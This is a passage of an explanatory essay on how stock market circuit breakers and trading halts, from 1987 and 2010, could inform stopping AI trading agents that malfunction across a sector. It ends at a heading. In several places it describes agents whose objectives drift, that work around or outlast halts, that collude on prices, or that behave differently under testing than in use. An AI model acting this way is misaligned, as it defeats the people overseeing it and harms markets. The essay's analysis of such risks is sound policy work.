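# Stock Market Circuit Breakers and Trading Halts as Models for Stopping a Sector-Wide AI Malfunction

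## Trading halts and the proposal to use them on AI

A trading halt is a stop to trading in one security or in a whole market. An official can order one, or a rule that an exchange has published in advance can trigger one automatically when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a set threshold. Such a rule is called a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the current when a house's wiring is overloaded. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, in response to the crash of October 1987. Regulators added rules for single stocks after the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

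In June 2026 a deputy governor of the Bank of England asked whether markets need a way to stop faulty AI models, comparable to a trading halt. AI researchers have also proposed circuit breakers for economies of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions, such as placing orders or running code, with little human involvement. The most ambitious version would be a sector-wide halt, which would stop one kind of activity at every firm in a sector at once. Market halts are the obvious precedent, so their intended purpose matters.

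### The crash of 19 October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, according to a 1998 report by the staff of the Working Group, a panel of US financial regulators. Much of the argument after the crash concerned a technique called portfolio insurance.

Portfolio insurance was a computer-calculated trading rule that pension funds and other large investors used to try to keep a portfolio from falling below a chosen floor. No insurer was involved. The investor held fewer shares as prices fell and more as they rose. In one simple version, the investor keeps *m* × (*V* − *F*) in stock and the rest in cash, where *V* is the portfolio's value, *F* is the floor and *m* is a number above 1. For example, with invented numbers, a fund with a portfolio of 100, a floor of 80 and *m* = 3 holds 60 in stock and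 40 in cash. If share prices drop 10 per cent, the stock is worth 54 and the fund 94. The rule now allows only 3 × (94 − 80) = 42 in stock, so the fund sells 12. In general, when prices fall by a fraction *r*, a fund that held stock worth *E* before the fall must sell (*m* − 1) × *r* × *E*.

This is a reasonable precaution for a single fund, but it causes trouble when many funds follow the rule and their sales move the price. Suppose that each unit of stock they sell lowers prices by a fraction *k*, and let *E* now stand for the combined holdings of all the insured funds. A first fall of *r* forces sales that cause a second fall of roughly *g* × *r*, where *g* = *k* × (*m* − 1) × *E*. The second fall forces a third of *g*² × *r*, and so on. If *g* is below 1, each fall is smaller than the last, and together they add up to about *r* / (1 − *g*). A first fall of 2 per cent therefore grows to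 4 per cent if *g* is 0.5, and to 20 per cent if *g* is 0.9. (These numbers are also invented, and the sum is approximate because the funds' holdings shrink as they sell.) Once *g* reaches 1, the falls no longer shrink from one round to the next.

This is a feedback spiral, a failure in which each participant's reaction provokes the next. The key quantity is *k*, the amount by which each sale lowers the price. It depends on how many buyers are present and whether they trust the prices on their screens. On 19 October, the number of buyers and their trust in those prices both fell as the day went on.

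The funds sold mainly stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because selling one contract was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. The futures traded in Chicago and the shares in New York. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between two prices for the same thing, normally keep prices in the two markets in line by buying futures and selling shares when futures become cheap relative to shares. On the day of the crash, this trade first spread the selling from Chicago to New York, then stopped working. Many large stocks opened late, so the published index was based partly on old prices, and arbitrageurs could no longer tell what they would get for the shares they sold. Futures sank well below the index, and traders in New York could easily read that gap as a forecast of further falls.

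WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation*, a trade-press account of the official inquiry, drew the same lesson from it, that stocks, options and futures "are really one market". It also described how hard it had been to reach the market, and reported that trading halts, overloaded systems and unanswered telephones had fuelled the fall.

Accounts differ on how much blame portfolio insurance deserves. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), a blog post that uses the 1987 crash as a warning about AI in finance, treats the crash simply as the result of portfolio insurance, which it calls an early form of algorithmic trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis* makes the more moderate claim that new computerised trading techniques turned a sell-off into a rout. The moderate version is easier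 to defend, because a spiral amplifies a fall that something else started. The case for a halt rests on that amplification, whatever caused the initial fall.

### The first circuit breaker

President Reagan appointed a commission to find out what had happened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), better known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, the investment banker Nicholas Brady, reported on 8 January 1988. According to *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, the commission wanted one federal agency to oversee the financial markets, along with "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts.

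The recommendation was for coordinated halts because the uncoordinated halts of 1987 may have helped to feed the crash. Trading had stopped in one stock and then another, at unpredictable moments, while other markets stayed open. An investor who cannot sell shares in New York will sell futures in Chicago instead, and an investor who fears that the next halt is minutes away will sell whatever can still be sold. Regulators thought trading would stop when buyers ran out, with or without rules, so they wanted halts that everyone knew about in advance. The Working Group's staff later said the 1988 rules were meant to replace these "ad hoc and destabilizing halts" with orderly, planned halts across all the equity markets.

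A planned halt also affects *k*. While trading is closed, potential buyers learn of the low prices, brokers answer their telephones, and dealers find out who can still pay. When the market reopens, there should be more buyers for each seller, so the same forced sale should do less damage.

John Phelan, who ran the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the commission's analysis but, as the Los Angeles Times reported, did not endorse additional circuit breakers. Wall Street traders generally thought the commission's proposals too radical. In May 1988 the Working Group proposed a halt when the Dow had fallen 250 points, and a further two-hour halt if the fall reached 400 after reopening. The Dow stood at about 2,250 on the eve of the crash, so these thresholds were falls of roughly 11 and 18 per cent from that level. Robert Kirby, who had sat on the Brady Commission, thought this far too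 late. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. Brady himself was content with "about 80% of what is needed" and found only federal control of margin requirements missing, which set how much of their own money investors must put up when they trade on credit.

Margin rules matter here because regulators never meant halts to be the only safeguard. Gould (1988), presenting the Working Group's conclusions to Congress that June, listed coordinated circuit breakers alongside prudent margins as ways to reduce the danger that a steep fall in share prices posed to the financial system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1988), which regulates US stock markets, gave a reason for planning halts in advance that still holds: large institutions now dominated trading, so substantial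 volatility could return.

The exchanges adopted the rule in 1988. By 1996 a 250-point fall in the Dow would have halted trading for 30 minutes and a 400-point fall for an hour, but neither halt had ever occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.1 per cent of the Dow, which made the rule much more sensitive even though nobody had changed it. The SEC wanted looser limits, so that trading would stop only for declines of "historic proportions".

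### Five ways to stop trading

Markets now have several tools for stopping trading, and people debating AI tend to treat them as one. The dollar figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Tool | What sets it off | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A broad index falls past a fixed threshold | All stock trading | US exchanges halt when the S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous close |
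| Price band | An order would trade outside a moving range around the recent price | Only trades outside the range | Under the US rule called limit up-limit down, a stock with a band of $95 to $105 cannot trade at $94 |
| Single-stock pause | A stock's price stays at the edge of its band | Trading in that stock | The same stock sticks at $95, and the exchange pauses it while other stocks trade on |
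| Officially ordered halt | An official decides that trading should stop | Whatever the order names | The SEC suspends trading in a company whose public statements it doubts |
| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program finds that one participant has gone wrong | That firm, program or model | A broker cuts off a client's program that keeps sending the same order by mistake |

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when the market falls 7 per cent, whether the cause is a war, a failed bank or a faulty program. Much of its appeal is that it works without anyone knowing the cause, which nobody does in the first minutes of a crash. Its drawback is that it also stops participants whose systems are working properly. A kill switch stops only the source of the problem and can work before prices have moved, but someone must first identify that source and have the means to cut it off. An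 official can order a halt in circumstances that no rule foresaw, but trading continues until the official decides.

"Circuit breaker" also has meanings other than a market halt. Programmers use the term for software that stops sending requests to a failing service, and AI researchers use it for a training technique meant to interrupt a model's harmful outputs, as in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

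### The question Breeden asked

Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of a stop aimed at AI in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. She started from how fast AI was improving, saying that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. Central banks, she said, had been caught by surprise that spring. She expected finance to become more autonomous quickly, with agents paying for goods, devising and executing trading strategies, and finding weaknesses in computer systems.

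She said that if many trading agents respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The danger grows if the agents' objectives drift from what their owners intended or what public policy requires, a problem she linked to the misalignment seen in some AI models. It is therefore no longer enough for supervisors to check that each firm manages its own models well. Someone also has to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do together.

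She said the Bank was already experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The aim was to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She said such work could also explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether designers could build public policy aims into the agents' objectives, and whether guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" are needed to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

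Breeden raised a market-wide AI halt as one item on a research agenda. She gave no threshold, did not say who would trigger the halt, and announced neither a rule nor a consultation on one. Some of the press went further. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed kill switches among "measures under consideration", and Computer Weekly wrote that the Bank "is exploring the use of kill switches". *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, stayed closer to the speech and presented the matter as a question of whether to have such guardrails at all. The stronger accounts had some basis, since Breeden was preparing for new regulation of some kind. She also said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that a human cannot realistically approve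 every action an agent takes, and that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

Her question also leaves the design open, because "circuit breakers or kill switches" could describe several different mechanisms. In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker would already stop trading if faulty AI models drove the S&P 500 down 7 per cent, because the rule applies whatever the cause. A new guardrail would have to do something more. It might act earlier, on signs in the agents' behaviour before prices collapse. It might stop only the AI systems while people go on trading, or it might also cover activity that never passes through a stock exchange.

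Breeden discussed the regulation of increasingly autonomous AI again in September, in a recorded episode for the Wharton business school, Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, called for safeguards to develop in step with the authority that firms give to agents. Business Quarter's article on the committee's assessment, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), mentions no plan for a halt. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), treats the fast pace of AI development and the move to systems that act as reasons to speed up the groundwork for safe adoption, but not to "rush to write rules". It also expects risk to shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm as AI goes from recommending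 actions to taking them.

### How much trading AI agents do now

Traders doubt that the problem is close. St. Clair (November 2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, both because an agent might go rogue and because human relationships still matter in their business. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but they also know better than most people how trades come about. Their first reason matters here because the same risk that leads a central banker to consider a halt leads traders to expect that firms will hold agents back.

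The two sides hardly disagree about how AI is used now. Breeden told her audience in Sintra that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited. The two sides disagree about how long this will last. Breeden said that it "could change quickly", and the Bank has come to sound more worried in little more than a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of ready buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England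 warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The two statements are compatible, since the first described the present and the second a possibility.

Surveys give higher numbers, but these are easy to misread. The Bank of England and the FCA published one in October 2026. Business Quarter reports that 80 per cent of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that a human still controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The shares add up to 150 per cent, so many firms must appear in more than one group. They also cover financial services in general, so an agent that answers customers' letters counts as much as one that buys bonds.

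Another widely reported figure, that 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI, comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which CNA cited in its report on Breeden's speech. That figure seems to overstate actual use. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon of what appears to be the same survey, reports that over half of firms are experimenting with agents but only about 21 per cent are past the pilot stage. None of these numbers measures the share of trading that agents carry out on their own, which anyone designing a halt would most like to know. The 2 per cent with broad autonomy is probably the best rough guide, and it suggests that, unlike the Brady Commission, the designers of an AI halt still have time before the first crash.

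### A stop made for spirals

Breeden's warning covers two different failures. In one, agents would react alike to the same event and then to one another's trades, producing a feedback spiral much like the one in 1987, only faster. Trading halts are an encouraging precedent for this failure, at least in principle, because most of the harm in a spiral comes from the reactions. A halt that lasts long enough for buyers to come in and people to check their prices can stop the spiral.

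A halt may not stop an AI system whose objective has drifted. For example, an agent told to reduce a bank's holdings of a bond might come to pursue that goal regardless of cost, even selling into a falling market. If the exchange halted, the agent would look for another place to sell, break the order into smaller pieces, or wait, and it would carry on when trading resumed. This is a persistent malfunction, in which a system keeps pursuing a harmful course and adjusts to obstacles without needing others to react. In the arithmetic of portfolio insurance, a halt helps by reducing *g*, the strength of the reaction to each fall. Here losses would mount even if *g* were zero, because the agent itself starts each new fall.

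The same fault could also appear in many places at once. Many firms build their products and agents on the same foundation model, a large AI model used as a common base, and a flaw in that model may reach all of them without any agent copying another. From outside, this might look exactly like herding, with many sellers and falling prices, and a trigger that measures only prices could not tell the two apart. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, which would make the flaw harder to find beforehand.

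A trading halt gives people time, which the market lacked in 1987. It is less clear what a halt can do about an AI system that will still be acting in the same harmful way when the halt ends.

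## Checking whether a pause would remove the cause

Anyone designing a halt should first ask what keeps the failure going and whether that cause will still be there when the halt ends. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a good test case because investigators reconstructed much of it second by second. Prices recovered after a five-second pause at the bottom of the fall, although the program that had started the trouble was still selling.

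### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Markets were nervous that day about Greek government debt. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, the main US share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They rebounded almost as quickly. The plunge began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), according to the report's summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

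By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. The same group had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

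The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and never hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold some 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. This trading raised the volume, and the fund group's program, which followed volume, sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, which carried the fall into the stock market, as in 1987.

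With few other buyers left, the fast traders began passing contracts to one another, which investigators called "hot-potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Standing orders to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds.

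At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called stop logic paused trading in the E-mini. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and stop logic acts when a chain of them would push the price too far because too few buyers are waiting. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives the limit for the E-mini as 6 index points, a little over half a per cent. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held the same kind of auction that opens each trading day to set a single starting price, and returned to continuous trading. The price steadied, began to rise, and by 3:08 had regained nearly all it had lost in the plunge.

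Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the pause, while the E-mini was recovering. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too fast. Each system stopped at its own threshold, and staff then had to decide whether to carry on. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, describes firms that could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right.

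Sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, which are prices far from the market that dealers post only because they must quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered because the indices had not fallen far enough.

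### How much credit the pause deserves

CME Group (2010) claimed that its five-second pause allowed traders to supply the missing liquidity, "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium", but CME was defending its own product. The regulators were more careful. In slides from May 2010, the staffs of the SEC and CFTC (2010) wrote that the rebound "begins with" the stop logic, which describes only the timing. In their final report, they went a little further and cited the episode as evidence that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

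Prices recovered after the pause even though heavy selling continued. By 2:45 the fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, so its average pace more than doubled after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade by account, found that the slower intermediaries, whom they call market makers, also sold after the pause, unloading contracts they had bought early in the crash. Since prices rose despite this selling, many more buyers must have come in after 2:45:33 than before.

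Nobody can show that the pause brought the buyers in, because there is no similar crash without a pause to compare with this one. The E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and some buyers may have come simply because the price was low.

Researchers have found such comparisons for other halts, with discouraging results. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the UK government, describes a study by Lee, Ready and Seguin that matched halts in single stocks with "pseudo halts", price moves of similar size in the same stock when trading had continued. Compared with the pseudo halts, real halts were followed by three days of higher trading volume and one day of higher volatility. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion studied the Tel Aviv exchange, which closed during the 1987 crash because orders were so one-sided. The closure smoothed price movements around the crash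 but did not change how far prices fell in the long run.

That last result is what we would expect if the fall was justified. Eugene Fama argued, as Subrahmanyam also reports, that price limits may only delay the move to the right price. But on 6 May most shares were back near their earlier prices within half an hour, so the pause can hardly have just delayed a justified fall. The single-stock study is also weak evidence about the E-mini, because it covers halts that exchange officials ordered, often over company news, and measures effects over the following days. The E-mini pause lasted five seconds in a market that had run out of buyers.

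Better support for the pause comes from comparing how fast investors sold in different crashes. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) estimated how far prices should have fallen in several crashes, given the quantities sold. The temporary fall was larger than they predicted in two flash crashes and smaller in 1929, which suggested to them that rapid selling makes a temporary fall worse and slower selling steadies prices. If so, the market lacked time in 2010. The pause gave it only five seconds, though, and the fund group could have given it far more time by spreading its sale over the afternoon.

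The pause probably shortened the fall in the E-mini, though nobody can measure by how much. It did not help individual shares, where the firms' own pauses caused much of the damage. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. Everyone could see if they all stood or all sat, and a common pause would likewise have been better than hundreds of separate ones.

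### Why buyers wait for a known price

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, used the limits of ordinary orders to explain why buyers stay away when prices are absurdly low. A market order buys at once at whatever price is available, while a limit order buys only at a chosen price or better. Neither lets a trader make the size of a purchase depend on everything that matters, such as how much others still have to sell and how many other buyers are on the way. This is a small problem on a calm day, because the next price will be close to the last one. But when a very large volume of selling hits the market, a trader who sends a market order on seeing a price of 90 may pay 85 or 98.

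A simplified calculation, not Greenwald and Stein's own model, shows how strongly uncertainty about the fill price can discourage buying. Suppose a cautious buyer expects to gain *d* on each share but is unsure of the share's true worth, with a standard deviation of *s*, and of the price at which the order will fill, with a standard deviation of *u*. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the usual textbook treatment of risk makes the order proportional to *d* / (*s*² + *u*²). When *u* is twice *s*, the buyer orders only a fifth as much as when the fill price is known (*u* = 0), even though the expected gain is the same. If every buyer does this, the price has to move much further to attract enough buyers for each forced sale.

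A pause followed by an auction removes most of *u*. Traders can state how much they would buy at each price, see what others are offering, and change their minds before any trade happens. All the orders then fill at a single price. The E-mini reopened this way, which is a reason to think that even a five-second pause could have helped. Most of the traders were computers, which can revise an order in far less than five seconds.

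The fall in Procter & Gamble's stock that afternoon fits the theory well. A minute before its low, the stock was down 23 per cent, and Berman estimated that $25 million from buyers at that price could have stopped the fall. No such buyers came forward, and the stock was down 36 per cent before it rose more than 25 per cent in the next five minutes. Potential buyers also could not be sure a purchase would stand, because the exchanges set the 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades only after the close. A firm that bought shares very cheaply and resold them at a normal price could have had the purchase cancelled and still had to deliver the shares it had sold.

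Halts can also help by giving investors time to answer margin calls, which are brokers' demands for more cash to cover losses. A broker who hears nothing from a client may suspect a default and place orders that will trigger a sale if prices fall further. Subrahmanyam explains that such orders make a falling market even more one-sided, and that a halt may restore the broker's confidence before they are needed.

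All these benefits depend on people learning something new during the halt. In its survey of the theory, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers look better in models where some participants know more than others. If everyone already knows everything relevant, a pause just postpones the same trades.

### When a pause works

A pause can end a failure only if it stops the activity that keeps the failure going, new buyers or new information can arrive during the pause, and the pressure is weaker when activity resumes. The E-mini met these conditions reasonably well. It traded only on CME's platform, so the pause stopped all of the hot-potato trading, and buyers could still place orders. The fund group had not finished selling, but other traders no longer reacted to its sales by selling too. Individual shares had no common pause, and the private pauses drove buyers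 away.

A weaker reaction from portfolio insurance would also reduce the total fall in prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad news lowers prices by 2 per cent and that every fall of 1 per cent causes another of 0.8 per cent. The second fall is then 1.6 per cent, and the total is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 per cent. The news itself accounts for only a fifth of that, and the rest comes from the reaction to earlier falls.

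A pause after the second round would come when prices have fallen 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 per cent. If buyers arrive during the pause and the reaction drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the next fall is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 per cent, and the one after that is about 0.14. Together, all the rounds after the pause add about 0.7, so the total fall is about 4.3 per cent. The pause prevents more than half the damage without changing the original news.

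The halt achieves this only by changing the reaction. If the reaction is still 0.8 when trading resumes, the fall continues and reaches 10 per cent a little later. If the halt has frightened participants and the reaction is now 0.9, the total fall is 18 per cent. The confused stoppages of 1987 and the private pauses of 2010 may both have had some of this effect.

The arithmetic is different for a persistent malfunction, because a halt prevents at most the harm that would have occurred during it. An AI agent might do the same amount of harm every minute, around the clock, by making bad payments or selling a bond at a loss. If a 15-minute halt stops the agent completely and the agent then carries on as before, the halt prevents 15 of the day's 1,440 minutes of harm, or about 1 per cent. If the agent has a daily target and works faster afterwards to catch up, the halt prevents none. Halving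 the day's harm would take a 12-hour halt, and even that would work only if the agent did not catch up.

The fund group's selling program in 2010 was a simple case of catching up after a pause. The market stopped for five seconds, but the program still sold all 75,000 contracts. Its only objective was the sale, and it needed no intelligence to persist. Its selling rate followed trading volume, which was high after the market reopened.

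A designer can therefore begin by asking whether the harm would soon die out if every other participant stopped reacting. If so, the failure is a spiral and a halt may work, but the designer must also ask what will have changed by the time activity resumes. Otherwise, the failure is a persistent malfunction, and someone has to correct or disconnect its source.

### Do AI agents herd?

Researchers have started to test in simulated markets whether agents built on similar models herd. The results are mixed, so herding is a less clear case for a halt than it first appears.

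The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is running the simulations that Breeden mentioned in Sintra. *Project Logos* (2026) compares simulated portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. Both face the same controlled conditions, and researchers watch how the LLM managers interpret information, divide up their capital and respond to constraints over time. BIS also plans to study whether the agents amplify stress and to test ways to change their behaviour, which is the work most relevant to halts. In June 2026 BIS still listed the project as ongoing and had announced no findings.

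*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a different experiment, in which AI agents took the place of investors in a mutual fund. Each agent chose whether to withdraw its money early or wait until the fund's investment matured. Each early withdrawal makes waiting less attractive for the others. Everyone should withdraw if the investment is weak enough and wait if it is strong enough. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a run on the fund can start without any bad news.

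Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. In the middle range these agents coordinated sharply, all leaving when the investment's strength was below a certain level and all staying when it was above. When the researchers added a risk that the investment would default, the agents left far too often, even when staying was the better choice on average. The researchers attributed this to the "hot stove effect", in which an agent avoids an action after a few losses and so never learns that it is usually profitable.

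The LLM agents mostly ignored the default risk because they calculated the average return and acted on that. But in the middle range, agents with identical instructions predicted the others' choices differently, so some left and some stayed. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the strength of the investment, their behaviour became more consistent and came close to what the theory predicts.

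The experiment did not include halts, but its results are relevant to what a halt could achieve. Q-learning agents that leave the fund because of past losses would return from a 15-minute halt with the same learned behavior. Their run on the fund is a spiral because each exit encourages the next, but a halt might not weaken that reaction at all. Someone would have to use the time to retrain or restrict the agents, or to bring in investors who behave differently. LLM agents may be easier to influence, since the information they received changed how they acted. An official statement during a halt might persuade them to stay, or it might give them all the same reason to leave.

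Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found much stronger herding. They gave three LLMs a position in one stock and tested them with false news, including the fake press release that in 2000 cut the value of Emulex, a US company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order, all at nearly the same time.

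They also ran a version with no false news, in which a crash like the one in 2010 was already under way and the agents sold because prices were falling. Their selling deepened the fall from 9.2 per cent to 17.3 per cent. If the 9.2 per cent counts as the first shock, the agents multiplied it by about 1.9, which corresponds to a reaction of roughly 0.47 in the arithmetic above. This figure is rough because the 9.2 per cent fall already includes some reactions among the other traders.

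Both crashes involve herding, but they need different remedies. In the first, the agents respond to the headline. They would sell even if they ignored one another, but only once, because they would then have nothing left to sell. A halt helps most in this case if it begins before the orders fill and lasts long enough for someone to show that the headline is false. The agents must also be able to withdraw their orders when they learn this. In the second crash, the agents respond to one another's sales, so a halt that brings in buyers could shrink the fall.

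In the simulation, the exchange's pause under the US limit up-limit down rule did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline, so it did not help. Two controls on the agents removed both effects. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set hard limits on losses. These controls were closer to kill switches than to trading halts because they acted on each agent rather than on the market.

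The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Anand and colleagues found disagreement in a situation with no obviously right answer, while a report of disaster at a company gives any model a plain reason to sell. Wang and Saxena also built uniformity into their market by having hundreds of agents copy decisions measured in three models. Real agents would have different instructions and holdings, and would check the news at different times. Still, other work that Wang and Saxena cite supports their finding. Ross and colleagues found that LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary made the same pricing mistakes, and that more capable models behaved more alike.

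No one knows how many agents it would take to cause such a crash in a real market. Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That is far more than the 400 agents in the simulation, but those 400 were large relative to their small market, while most retail accounts are tiny relative to the market for a big stock. The danger would therefore come first in thinly traded shares.

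### Agents with the wrong objective

A pause would not remove the cause when an agent is pursuing the wrong objective, even if it is the only AI in the market. If a bank's agent keeps selling a bond at any price, regardless of what other sellers do, a halt only delays the losses. Trading algorithms that have learned to keep prices high without communicating would also resume trading after a halt with their strategies unchanged.

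The table sorts the failures discussed so far by what would happen to them without any reactions, and by what a pause could do.

| Failure | If nobody reacted to anyone else | What a pause could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sell because prices are falling | The fall would end with the first shock | Shrink the fall, if buyers arrive or the agents' behaviour changes |
| Agents all sell on one false headline | They would still sell, but only once | Prevent the sale, if someone exposes the headline before the orders fill |
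| One agent sells regardless of price | It would go on selling | Delay the harm |
| A flaw in a shared foundation model gives many firms' agents the same wrong objective | All of them would go on | Delay the harm, which then resumes at every firm |
| One persistent agent sets off a spiral | The agent would go on alone | Shrink the reactions of others while the agent carries on |

The last case may be the most likely in practice. Breeden described it when she warned that similar agents could amplify stress, especially if their objectives drift. It also resembles the 2010 flash crash, when a program that ignored the price set off a spiral among traders who were behaving normally. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They were never willing to hold more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and they sold when they neared that limit,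 as they did on any other day. The market recovered partly because the program had a fixed amount to sell and finished within six minutes of the pause.

An AI agent might have no such end point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent pushes the price down by 0.5 per cent every hour, and that other traders react with a strength of 0.8. Each push then grows to 2.5 per cent, and the price falls about 15 per cent in six hours. If a halt lowers the reaction to 0.3 and it stays there, each push grows to only about 0.7 per cent, and the price falls about 4.3 per cent in six hours. The fall is much smaller, but it continues for as long as the agent keeps pushing.

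A kill switch alone can also fail to stop a fall in prices. Even if the owner disconnects the agent as soon as it has pushed prices down 2 per cent, the other traders are already reacting to one another, and with a reaction of 0.8, prices still fall 10 per cent. Mixed cases therefore call for both a halt to weaken the reactions and a kill switch to remove the source. If only one is available, the choice depends on how much of the harm comes from the source and how much from the reactions.

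Berman made a similar distinction about the price bands that regulators were then considering for single stocks. He said the bands were promising but treated the symptom and not necessarily the cause, which might be a single order too large for the available buyers. Subrahmanyam, who was more sceptical of halts in general, also thought regulators should concentrate on the root causes of sudden falls.

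Finding the cause takes much longer than a halt lasts. The CFTC needed a few weeks to assemble the records for the E-mini, which trades in one place. The SEC needed about three months for shares, which trade in many places with different data formats. Even then, the role of the large order remained in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund group had never sent orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which do.

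The designer of a halt therefore has to decide mostly in advance which failures a pause could end, by testing agents in simulations like those at BIS and the ECB. A recovery in prices after reopening does not prove that the cause has gone. In 2010, prices were rising strongly at 2:50 p.m. while the fund group's program was selling faster than before the pause, which only someone watching the seller's orders could have known.

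## Choosing what to measure and where to set the trigger

Once a designer has found a failure that a halt could end, they have to choose what triggers the halt. In stock markets the trigger is nearly always a price. In the US, the market-wide circuit breaker compares the whole market with the previous day's close, and limit up-limit down compares each stock with its own average price over the past few minutes.

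### The market-wide rule

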